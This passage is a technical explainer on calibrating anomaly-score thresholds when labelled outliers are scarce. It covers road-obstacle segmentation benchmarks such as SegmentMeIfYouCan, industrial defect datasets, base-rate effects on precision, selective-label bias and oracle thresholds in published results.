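# Calibrating anomaly scores for unknown objects when labelled examples are scarce

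## Anomaly scores, thresholds and what calibration means

Anomaly detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike a system's training data. An anomaly detector gives each input (a pixel, an object or a whole image) a number called the anomaly score. A higher score means that the input looks less like the normal data, the kinds of input engineers built the system to handle. An input of a kind absent from the training data is an outlier. Before the score can be used to stop a car or reject a faulty part, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Calibration means choosing this threshold, or rescaling the score, so that the alarms have known error rates. This would be routine statistics with thousands of labelled outliers, but outlier datasets are small and the next unknown object may resemble nothing in them.

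In the standard case, a car's camera feeds a neural network that assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car, person and sky. The network learned these classes from Cityscapes, a public collection of annotated street scenes. If a sleigh lies in the lane, the network still gives each of its pixels one of the 19 labels, because it has no class for sleighs and no output for "none of these". *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of road images with unfamiliar objects, includes sleighs among its obstacles. It defines an outlier as anything that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a colour missing from the training images is still normal. Some cases are unclear, such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car, but a sleigh is clearly an outlier.

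### Where a score comes from

For every pixel the network computes 19 numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive shares that add up to one:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest share. It works if the network puts nearly all the weight on one class for a familiar pixel and spreads it across several for an unfamiliar one. Chan and colleagues note that such networks tend to be overconfident on objects they were not trained on, so the network may label the sleigh a bicycle with a share of 0.99.

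The survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes a further fault, which is that softmax divides weight between similar classes. Suppose a pixel on the side of an odd-looking coach has a logit of 9 for bus, 9 for truck and 0 for everything else. Softmax splits the weight evenly between bus and truck, and the anomaly score is 0.50. A sleigh pixel with a logit of 5 for bicycle and 0 for the other 18 classes has a largest share of 0.89 and a score of 0.11, so the coach is ranked as more anomalous than the sleigh. Using the largest logit directly, with a low value counting as anomalous, puts the two in the right order (9 against 5). So does the energy score, which at its simplest is −log Σ exp(z_c) and comes to −9.7 for the coach and −5.1 for the sleigh. If the network gave the sleigh pixel a logit of 12 for bicycle, both methods would rank it as less anomalous than the coach.

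Other scores use the network's internal features, the vectors that describe how each part of the image looks, instead of the class shares. One version fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new pixel's features lie from the nearest class, in units of that class's spread (the Mahalanobis distance). PatchCore, a detector for factory inspection, stores features of patches from images of defect-free products. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) configures it to score an image by the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest stored patch.

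*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) applies the same idea to street scenes, without using any outliers in training. A pretrained encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a vector, and a clustering step condenses the vectors of each class into a limited set of representatives. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 per class. For each class, the method then computes a new patch's distance to the nearest representative and its class logit. A patch of an unknown object, such as a sleigh, should lie far from every representative and have a low logit for every class.

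Distance scores can be high for an unusual road surface with nothing lying on it, because the surface itself is far from the stored features. In Chan and colleagues' tests, two methods that rely on the statistics of Cityscapes did poorly on the obstacle images, where the road surface varies widely.

### From score to alarm

The rule that turns a score s into an alarm is short: raise one if s > θ, where θ is the threshold. What that rule does in practice is invisible from the number θ. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) make the point for particle physics in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. A rule such as "flag s > 15" has an unknown false-alarm rate until somebody compares it with the scores of ordinary data. Two quantities describe the rule, and Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, write them as the upper tails of two separate distributions:

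false-alarm rate = P(s > θ, given a normal input)

recall = P(s > θ, given an outlier)

Raising θ cuts into both tails, so false alarms and detections fall together. A small test set shows the arithmetic. It holds 100 outliers and 1,000 normal inputs, and at some threshold the counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

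The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is 95 out of 100, or 95%, and the miss rate is the remaining 5%. Together, the false-alarm rate and recall make up the operating point, which describes the detector's behaviour at this threshold. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 out of 145, or about 66%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of twice the correct alarms, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 190/245, or about 78%.

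Three further measures appear in nearly every paper on the subject, and each comes from moving the threshold through its whole range.

- **AUROC** is the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn outlier scores higher than a randomly drawn normal input, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect order.
- **Average precision**, which many authors call AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall.
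- **FPR95** is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. If no higher threshold reaches 95% in the example above, its FPR95 is 5%. Finding that threshold takes the test labels, which makes it an oracle threshold, one that a deployed system does not have.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when outliers are rare. In Chan and colleagues' obstacle images, obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels and normal road covers 39%; the remaining pixels are excluded from the evaluation. A detector that finds every obstacle pixel at a false-alarm rate of 1% has an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet 1% of the road is 0.39% of all pixels, more than three times the area of the obstacles, so over three quarters of the flagged pixels are road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) prefer average precision for this reason in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous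 Driving*. On the same obstacle images, they list an average precision of 16% for the softmax score and 95% for the best newer method.

Average precision also depends on which normal pixels are counted. De Martino and colleagues tested their detector on LostAndFound, a set of street images with small obstacles. Average precision was 87% when they counted only the road region, as the benchmark does, but 0.2% over the full frame because of false alarms away from the road.

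A detector can also do well on one measure and badly on another. On a cleaned version of LostAndFound, Shoeb and colleagues list a method with an average precision of 84%, second best in their comparison, and an FPR95 of 100%. Most obstacle pixels score near the top, but more than 5% score so low that a threshold catching 95% of obstacle pixels also flags the entire road.

### Good ranking does not supply a threshold

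AUROC, average precision and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores, or rescaling them to lie between 0.90 and 0.91, leaves all three metrics unchanged, but a threshold that worked before may now flag everything or nothing. Choosing a threshold is therefore a separate problem from ranking outliers above normal inputs.

Even perfect ranking does not determine where to set the threshold. Zhang and Du point out that an AUROC of 1.0 is compatible with either a wide or a very narrow gap between the scores of normal inputs and those of outliers. If normal scores end at 0.2 and outlier scores begin at 0.8, almost any guess will separate them. If normal scores end at 0.500 and outlier scores begin at 0.501, a perfect threshold exists, but someone who has only normal scores is unlikely to find it.

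Deng tested detectors on photographs of real production defects, setting each threshold from 150 normal images with a target false-alarm rate of at most 10%. He used three random splits of the normal images. One detector had a high average AUROC of 0.974, but at the calibrated threshold it caught 70.7% of the point defects (small, localised flaws). These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC also includes other types of defect. Across the splits, AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the choice of normal images could nearly double the number of defects found, with recall on the same 33 defect images ranging from 45.5% to 87.9%.

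### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Authors use the word "calibrated" for three different achievements, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

**A known false-alarm rate** requires only normal data. For example, one can set aside 1,000 normal inputs not used in training (a calibration set), sort their scores in ascending order, and put the threshold at the 950th. Fifty scores lie above it, so about 5% of future normal inputs should raise an alarm, provided they resemble the calibration set. Because the procedure uses no outliers, it does not determine recall, and the sleigh may score above or below the threshold.

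PixOOD's score is calibrated in this sense. Vojíř and colleagues convert each patch's raw value into a rank among normal patches, so a threshold of 0.95 gives alarms on 5% of normal data. They call this rate the "false negative rate on the ID data" because they treat normal ("in-distribution") patches as the positive class. The phrase does not refer to the share of outliers missed. They estimate the conversion from the training images, with no separate calibration set, so the rate on a new road could differ.

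Setting a threshold for a known miss rate requires scores from outliers. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) reports thresholds set by false-alarm rate and by miss rate, using scores from healthy and faulty cases. A threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate missed 1.69% of the faults, and a threshold at a 5% miss rate gave false alarms on 1.42% of the healthy cases. The first threshold can be set from healthy scores alone, but measuring its miss rate requires faulty ones. The measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of outlier used to measure it. If a threshold catches 95% of stuffed toys and tree stumps, its miss rate for sleighs could be different, depending on how sleighs score.

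Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024) use the strictest definition of calibration in *Evaluating outlier probabilities*. An outlier probability is calibrated if, among inputs with the same score, the share of outliers equals that score. If 70 out of 100 inputs with similar scores are outliers, their scores should be about 0.7. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. A detector that gives every outlier 0.51 and every normal input 0.49 separates them perfectly, but the correct probabilities are 1 and 0.

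Gao and Tan (2006), in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, set out what such a probability requires. By Bayes' rule, for a score s,

P(outlier given s) = p(s given outlier) × P(outlier) / [p(s given outlier) × P(outlier) + p(s given normal) × P(normal)]

Normal data let us estimate only p(s given normal). The formula also needs the distribution of outlier scores and the frequency of outliers. Gao and Tan try to estimate both from unlabelled data. They assume that normal scores follow an exponential distribution and outlier scores follow a Gaussian, then fit a mixture of the two. The accuracy of the resulting probabilities depends on how well these assumed distributions match the real ones.

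Given a true probability p of an outlier, the threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error: raise an alarm when p exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad, it is 0.001. But the frequency of outliers varies with place and time. In Chan and colleagues' two image sets, outliers make up about 14% of the evaluated pixels in one and 0.3% in the other. A probability calibrated on the first set would be badly wrong on the second, even if sleighs and road surfaces received exactly the same scores in both.

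### What rarity does to an alarm

The test set in the table had one outlier for every ten normal inputs. Real roads are much emptier of sleighs. Keep the detector and the threshold as they were, with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and let one input in 10,000 be an outlier. Then

precision = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2%. In counts, 10,000 inputs contain one outlier, which raises an alarm 95% of the time, and 9,999 normal inputs, which raise about 500. The detector is no worse than it was when its precision was 66%. An alarm multiplies the odds of an outlier by 0.95/0.05 = 19 in both settings, but the starting odds were 1 to 10 in the test set and are 1 to 9,999 now. If each input is one video frame, at the 25 frames a second that de Martino and colleagues take as their real-time target, those 500 false alarms arrive in under seven minutes.

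Raising recall from 95% to 100% leaves precision at 0.2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.01% raises precision to about 49%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same pattern for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed that 2 records in 100,000 came from an attack. Even with perfect recall, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Reducing recall to 70% at that rate only lowered the share to 58%. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, partly because people who receive mostly false alarms learn to ignore every alarm.

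A precision of 0.2% is probably unusable for a car that brakes hard at every alarm, but it may be tolerable if the car only eases off the accelerator for a moment. With the numbers above, acting on every alarm is better than ignoring them all if a miss is more than about 526 times as harmful as a false alarm. That break-even ratio depends on the recall and on how often outliers occur, and neither can be estimated from normal data alone, however much is available.

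## Why labelled unknown objects are scarce

Road datasets contain few labelled outliers, and these cover only a small part of what can end up in a lane. One reason is that a car drives a long way between one strange object and the next.

### Rarity

If a car meets one unknown object per 100,000 km, 100 encounters take 10 million km of driving on average. This rate is only an illustration, because the true rate depends on the road and on what counts as unknown. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would need 500 days to cover that distance. If the cars average 50 km/h and each has one camera recording 25 frames a second, the fleet would collect 18 billion frames. If every object stays in view for four seconds, 10,000 of those frames would show one.

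The number of unknown objects a small fleet encounters also varies by chance. If encounters are independent and average one per 100,000 km, a car that drives 100,000 km has a 37% chance (e^−1) of encountering no unknown objects, and it needs to drive about 300,000 km for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If one unknown object in fifty is a sleigh, 10 million km of driving yields about two sleighs.

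The American robotaxi company Waymo searched almost exactly this much driving for *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), starting from 6,391,012 miles of logs, a little over 10 million km. Automatic rules cut these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, so 0.03% of the driving counted as unusual. Much of that is construction zones, cyclists and cars cutting in. Debris, which includes animals and furniture on the road, is one of the larger categories but makes up only part of the total.

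Searching by eye is slow too. For *SearchAD* (2026), Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues had annotators inspect all 423,798 images in a collection drawn from 11 driving datasets, looking for 90 rare classes such as deer, wheelbarrows and skateboards. The search took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, comes to over 7,000 hours of work. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50.

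Rare encounters still add up across a country. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

### No complete list of kinds

More driving adds examples, but mostly of kinds that are already common. The highway-inspection dataset *HighwayVerse* (2026) has 6,463 labelled cases, including 1,615 missing ditch covers and 1,434 cases of road debris, but only two damaged guardrails, one fire and one case of smoke. The fire and smoke cases are both in the test set, so using either to choose a threshold would leave no test case for that category. "Road debris" also covers varied objects, and a threshold that suits cardboard may not suit a steel cable.

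*AD4AD* (2026) calls the range of possible road hazards "virtually unbounded". The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much of that range a collection has missed. It says the chance that the next example is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 100 chance encounters, the next object has about a 40% chance of being a new kind. The estimate needs examples drawn at random from real traffic, so it does not work for most road datasets, which consist of objects that researchers picked themselves.

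### Putting objects on the road

Researchers place obstacles on the road rather than wait for them to appear. Nekrasov and colleagues staged 68 of the 70 sequences they recorded with unknown objects. Two spotters stood at either end of a quiet, slow road, a third person put the object down and a fourth drove. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and cleared the road. Labelling took about six hours per scene, or about 420 hours for the 70 sequences.

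These precautions limit what staged data can contain. The car never went above 50 km/h, and the props were things a person can carry, such as a computer monitor, a chair or a surfboard. Staged data therefore can't include a mattress falling off a lorry at motorway speed. The two natural sequences came from several hours of ordinary driving, and one shows a bucket on a highway.

Another approach is to collect images where odd objects are common. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues annotated images from Indian roads, where such objects include water tanks, piles of sand, animals and fruit from roadside stalls. This avoids the danger, but it still takes a lot of labour. Seven annotators worked for two months on the dataset, which has 2,120 annotated test images. The labels also come from only one country's roads.

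### Car, van or rickshaw

People may disagree on whether an object is an outlier even when they can see it clearly. Shoeb and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted definition of "outlier". Chan and colleagues added a separate obstacle task, in which anything on the road counts, familiar or not, because the line between car, van and rickshaw is blurred. They also exclude ambiguous regions from the evaluation by marking them "void".

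Other teams define anomalies differently. Laskar and colleagues mark auto-rickshaws void because they are common in India, but treat traffic cones as anomalies. In LostAndFound, children and bicycles count as anomalies, although Cityscapes, the usual training set, contains both. Chan and colleagues removed these and some faulty annotations, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. *DriveOSS* (2026), by Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, defines an outlier as an object outside the known classes that lies on or right beside the drivable surface. It counts a bin at the kerb but excludes one on the far side of the pavement from the evaluation.

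So one cannot simply pool labels from several datasets to get a larger sample. The void label also hides errors that would matter in use. A detector that flagged every auto-rickshaw would score no worse on Laskar and colleagues' benchmark, but it would raise alarms almost constantly on an Indian street.

### Commercial secrecy

The companies with the largest fleets probably hold the most examples, but they publish little. Waymo's release contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours of driving, and Waymo withholds the city names as confidential. Nekrasov and colleagues mention two earlier proprietary collections of real road anomalies, TOR4D and Rare4D, both recorded with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance).

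Academic benchmarks hold back test labels so that nobody can tune a method to them. Chan and colleagues keep theirs on their own server, a sensible precaution that leaves outsiders with 10 labelled images for one task and 30 for the other.

### What the public datasets contain

Chan and colleagues compared the datasets available in 2021 by number of images and kinds of object. Their own two datasets were small but varied, while LostAndFound had several times as many images but far fewer kinds of object. Later datasets are much larger. They include the collections by Nekrasov, Laskar and Yan and their colleagues, and AsRO, which was extracted from driving videos recorded in China by Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*.

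| Dataset | Images or frames | Scenes or sequences | Kinds of outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, test set (2016) | 1,203 | 13 scenes | 9 |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 100 | 100 scenes | 26 |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 327 | 8 scenes | 31 |
| ISSU, test sets (2024) | 2,120 | not given | one "anomaly" label |
| STU, sequences with outliers (2025) | 9,982 | 70 sequences | one "outlier" label |
| AsRO (2025) | 12,480 | 12 videos | 5 |
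| DriveOSS, sequences with outliers (2026) | 8,037 | 33 sequences | 6 broad categories |

AsRO has about 38 times as many images as RoadObstacle21 but only about a sixth as many kinds of object: traffic cones, road poles, dustbins, tricycles and groups of tricycles. *SearchAD* is far larger than any dataset in the table, but its 90 classes include fog, tunnels and police cars, so it is more a collection of rare sights than of unknown objects.

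The numbers of kinds in the last column are only a rough guide, because researchers count kinds differently. For LostAndFound, Chan and colleagues give 9, Zhao and colleagues 37, and Nekrasov and colleagues 42. Embacher and colleagues found that OpenAD, a dataset with 206 automatically generated classes, lists "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" separately.

Image counts mislead for another reason. Most of the larger datasets consist of video, and thirty frames of one sleigh share the same sleigh, road and light. If the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

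n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per object, and ρ the correlation between the detector's results (hit or miss) on two frames of the same object. Suppose 1,200 frames show 40 objects, 30 frames each. They are equivalent to 1,200 independent examples if ρ is 0, about 50 if ρ is 0.8 (an assumed value), and 40 if ρ is 1. Rai and colleagues stress how strongly the outputs for consecutive frames are correlated, which they treat as an advantage because a detector can use one frame to steady its result on the next. But this correlation also makes the frame count a poor guide to how well one can estimate how often the detector misses a new object.

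The extra frames have some value because they show how this sleigh's score changes with distance as the car approaches. They do not show how a different sleigh, or a different kind of object such as a kangaroo, would score. Frames from one video should not be split between a calibration set and a test set, because the same object would then appear in both.

Some dataset builders accept fewer examples to get more variety. The COOOL benchmark, described in *2COOOL* (2025), has just over 200 dashcam videos, but they include kangaroos, wild boars and smoke drifting across the road.

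### Defects from the laboratory and from the factory

In industrial inspection, staging defects is cheap and safe because a researcher can simply scratch a good part. The defects in MVTec AD, the most widely used dataset, were made by hand. But staged defects lack variety. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent datasets contain only 4 to 5 types of defect, while a real one, such as VAD, may have more than 20. VAD consists of 5,000 production images of a single component.

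Detectors have passed an AUROC of 0.999 on MVTec AD, but the best of the eight that Baitieva and colleagues tested on VAD reached 0.88. The origin of the defects may not explain the whole gap, because VAD also includes wrongly assembled parts, which are harder to detect than scratches. Datasets of real defects can also lack variety. Baitieva and colleagues note that some contain just a few defective objects photographed from several sides. Like the video frames, these images show the same objects repeatedly.

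In *ISP-AD*, Krassnig and Gruber (2025) collected defects directly from the floor of a factory that makes a decorative car part by pressing ink through stencils onto plastic foil. Some defects are tiny, such as fibres, scratches and pinholes. Others cover a larger area, such as misaligned patterns or strokes left by the squeegee that spreads the ink. No single lighting set-up shows them all, so the inspection system uses three.

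Krassnig and Gruber's dataset has 312,674 fault-free image patches and 246,375 defective ones, but software generated 245,664 of the defective patches. Only 711 are real, and some of those show the same defect in a different position. Compliance rules limited the release to one product design. Krassnig and Gruber also had too few defects to include a validation split, which an engineer would normally use to tune a threshold.

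Labels for normal data can be wrong as well. Krassnig and Gruber checked 500 supposedly fault-free training patches by hand and estimated that 2–5% contained defects the earlier inspection had missed. Some were borderline, but others were plainly visible dust and fibres.

### Misses that nobody hears about

A deployed detector's decisions could in principle provide the missing labels, if somebody later found out which ones were wrong. How many errors are discovered depends on the sector. In manufacturing, a customer may return a faulty part that passed inspection. If the manufacturer has kept the part's image and score, it becomes a labelled miss, although it may arrive months late and customers return only the parts whose faults they notice.

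When a car's detector raises an alarm, a reviewer can check it against the video. If the detector misses an object and the car drives past it, nobody finds out unless they search the records. The misses that do come to light are mainly those that led to a collision or made a driver intervene, and these are unlikely to be typical. Fraud detection has the opposite problem. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that nobody gets to verify the cases a system classifies as fraud, so its false alarms stay hidden.

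Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to medicine, where Begg and Greenes described "verification bias" in 1983. This bias can make a test's measured accuracy wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

Logging only alarms produces the same bias. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes how the developers of BADAS-2.0, a collision-warning model, gathered part of its training data. They ran the previous model over millions of unlabelled drives, and human reviewers saw only the clips that exceeded a risk threshold. As a way of finding training examples this is efficient, and the developers also searched by weather, road type and detected objects to fill known gaps. As a way of measuring recall it would fail, because the labelled outliers all have scores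 above the logging threshold θ. For any threshold θ′ at or above θ,

apparent recall at θ′ = recall at θ′ / recall at θ

Suppose a fleet passes 100 unknown objects and the detector raises an alarm for 60, all of which reviewers confirm. Measured on these labels, the detector's recall is 100%, although its true recall is 60%. A stricter threshold that catches 45 of the objects appears to have a recall of 75%, when its true recall is 45%. Thresholds below the alarm threshold θ can't be evaluated, because the log contains no objects that scored below θ.

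Comparing two detectors on logged objects alone can rank the worse one higher. Suppose the old detector caught 60 of 100 unknown objects, and only those 60 were logged. A new detector catches 50 of the logged objects and 30 of the 40 that the old one missed. Its true recall is 80%, against 60% for the old detector, but its recall on the logged objects is 83%, against 100%.

Reviewed alarms give an unbiased estimate of precision. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) adds that if the choice of cases to label depends only on information the model has already used, the labelled cases can still be used to check whether its outlier probabilities are correct, even though recall and AUROC are biased. With a hard cut-off at θ, however, this check covers only scores above θ.

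Datasets can acquire the same bias before anyone trains a detector. Waymo's mining rules rely on automatic labels from existing detection and tracking software, so objects the software misses are less likely to enter the collection. Embacher and colleagues had every image inspected by hand partly because pre-selection can drop difficult cases. Pre-selection also makes rare objects look more frequent than they are. In CODA, a pre-selected dataset, rare classes are often about ten times as common as in *SearchAD*, so an estimate of outlier frequency from such a collection would be far too high.

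The direct remedy is to review a random sample of the images that raised no alarm. If one image in 10,000 contains an outlier and the detector misses 40% of these outliers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about four misses. Reviewing the whole sample at a minute per image would take almost 1,700 hours.

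## How benchmarks choose thresholds and what their results omit

Researchers use most of their labelled outliers to test and compare detectors. Many benchmarks also use these labels to choose the threshold, so the published score measures the detector at a setting that its user could not have found beforehand.

### Curves, fixed recall and the best possible F1

AUROC and average precision avoid choosing a threshold by covering all of them. AUROC is the average recall over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. For average precision (AP), one lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision P at each step, weighted by the recall R gained there:

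AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n

An AP of 90% does not tell an engineer at which step to stop.

FPR95 measures the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one where recall reaches 95%. That threshold depends on the lowest-scoring outliers in the test set, which a small sample represents worst. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) also reports FPR90 to account for the dependence on the threshold. This adds a second point on the same curve, but finding it also requires outlier labels.

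Some papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. They treat normal inputs as the positive class, as Vojíř and colleagues do, so FPR95 becomes the share of outliers missed at that threshold. Setting the threshold this way requires no outliers, but measuring FPR95 still does. In the simulated industrial test described earlier, FPR95 would be 1.42% with the threshold set on outliers and 1.69% with it set on normal data.

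A fourth common metric, F1-max, is the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test set. Baitieva and colleagues consider it useful for applications where the final decision matters more than the raw score. But it relies on an oracle threshold, so it measures what the detector could achieve if the best threshold were known in advance. F1-max remains standard. *One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, evaluates detection by AUROC, AP, F1-max and a region-based area score, none of which requires a threshold chosen in advance.

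Different oracle criteria can also lead to very different thresholds. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses the threshold that maximises the sum of precision and recall for each product category. Suppose one threshold gives 50% precision and 50% recall, and a stricter one gives 100% precision and 5% recall. Maximising the sum would select the stricter threshold (1.05 against 1.00), even though it misses 95% of the defect pixels. Maximising F1 would select the first threshold, which has an F1 of 50%, compared with under 10% for the stricter one.

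### SegmentMeIfYouCan's default masks

For their road benchmark, Chan and colleagues keep the test labels on a server and ask participants to submit anomaly scores. The default procedure turns these scores into masks, images that mark each pixel as obstacle or not. It uses the threshold δ* with the highest pixel-level F1 on the test labels:

δ* = argmax over δ of 2 × precision(δ) × recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

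Hiding the labels stops participants from tuning their detectors to the test set, but the server's software still tunes the threshold to that set. Chan and colleagues encourage participants to submit their own masks instead, but participants have little labelled data for tuning. The labelled validation images contain 16 anomalies for one task and 45 obstacles for the other, and Chan and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on these images because they do not represent the test data.

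The default procedure also takes a minimum component size from the test labels. It deletes every predicted component smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly task or 50 pixels in the obstacle task, limits based on the smallest labelled objects. The best detector in the 2021 results was "maximized entropy", a network trained to spread probability evenly across its classes on objects borrowed from everyday photographs. On the obstacle images, the size filter cut its false components from 758 to 158 and raised its average component-level F1 from 30.3% to 54.2%. An engineer who did not know the size of the smallest obstacle would have to guess the limit.

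Chan and colleagues checked whether the default threshold, δ*, puts some detectors at a disadvantage. They varied the threshold and compared each detector's component F1 at δ* with the best it could reach. The gap was small for most detectors and never exceeded 4.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that δ* allows a fair comparison. The check doesn't show how the detectors would perform at a threshold chosen without labels, because both thresholds it compares depend on the labels.

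### One row of the 2021 table

On the obstacle images, maximized entropy had an FPR95 of 0.8%, which sounds nearly perfect. But obstacles cover only 0.12% of all pixels in these images, while the rest of the road covers 39.08%. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector therefore flags

- obstacle pixels: 0.95 × 0.12% = 0.114% of all pixels
- road pixels: 0.008 × 39.08% ≈ 0.313% of all pixels

Precision is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.313), or about 27%. In an average image of two million pixels, this comes to about 2,280 correctly flagged pixels and 6,250 wrongly flagged ones. FPR95 is the same whether the wrongly flagged pixels form one large patch or a hundred specks.

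The same row of the table gives an F1 of 79.6%, but F1 is only about 42% at the FPR95 threshold. The reported F1 comes from a stricter threshold. For example, a threshold that catches 80% of the obstacle pixels and flags 0.07% of the road would give an F1 of 79%. The detector therefore does not reach 95% recall and an F1 near 80% at the same threshold. At the F1 threshold, maximized entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even with the size filter and a lenient rule that required an overlap of just over 25%.

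The F1-maximising threshold also depends on how common outliers are in the test set. It could change in a dataset where outliers are far more common, even if the detector scored obstacles and road the same way in both. In the benchmark's anomaly images, outliers cover 13.83% of the pixels and normal content covers 82.17%.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1, obstacle images | F1, anomaly images |
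|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 95% | 0.8% | 42% | 95% |
| Stricter threshold | 80% | 0.07% | 79% | 89% |

The same detector gets a higher F1 with the stricter threshold on the obstacle images and with the looser one on the anomaly images. On ordinary roads, maximising F1 would require a much stricter threshold than either, because most frames contain no unknown object. The benchmark's δ* would therefore be the wrong setting for a car, even if the detector scored known and unknown objects on the road exactly as it does in the benchmark.

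Newer detectors score well above the 2021 results. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a component F1 of 70.1% on the obstacle images, against 54.2% for maximized entropy. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that set a new best result in the obstacle task. They choose the threshold for separating individual objects by maximising pixel F1 on labelled validation data. This choice doesn't use the test labels, but it still requires labelled outliers.

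*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.89% in the anomaly task. That is more than three times the 0.8% in the example above, but it implies a precision of about 85% given the proportions of outlier and normal pixels in the anomaly test set. FPR95 values therefore can't be used to compare precision across datasets with different shares of outliers.

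The 2021 table rounds FPR95 to one decimal place, which becomes a problem as detectors improve. On the obstacle images, a reported 0.1% could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which corresponds to precision from 85% down to 66%. The obstacle scores also omit false alarms away from the road, which were common in the full-frame test by de Martino and colleagues.

Chan and colleagues write that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". One reason is that the datasets are far too small to represent every kind of anomaly. Another is that researchers may gradually fit their methods to the benchmark, even though the labels are hidden, because each published ranking influences what they try next.

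### Good parts cleared at a 2% miss rate

In factory inspection, a detector saves work by clearing good parts so that people check only the rest. Baitieva and colleagues measure this directly with "presorted good at 2%" (PG2), the share of good parts a detector clears when it misses 2% of the bad ones. They argue that AUROC does not account for the relative importance of missed defects and false alarms, while in production a missed defect costs much more.

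On VAD, the dataset of real production defects, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of eight detectors, 88.0%, but ranked fifth by PG2, at 16.5%. Out of 1,000 good parts, it would clear 165 and send 835 to an inspector. MMR would clear 276 with an AUROC of 87.6%, and MSFlow would clear 266 with an AUROC of 84.4%. A detector that assigned random scores would clear 2% of the good parts, and DRAEM, one of the eight, did slightly worse.

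PG2 is one minus the false-alarm rate at 98% recall. This is much closer to what a factory needs to know than AUROC is, but the threshold also comes from the labelled test defects. With 100 bad parts in the test set, the detector may miss two, so the threshold goes just below the third-lowest score among them. Adding a few unusually subtle defects could move that threshold a long way. A factory starting a new production line has no labelled defects, so it lacks the information used to set the threshold for PatchCore's 16.5%.

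Test labels can also influence a result before anyone chooses a threshold. Baitieva and colleagues criticise the widespread practice of using the test set to decide when to stop training or to select the best training round and report only that one. They fix the number of rounds in advance instead.

### Submitted masks in the VAND challenges

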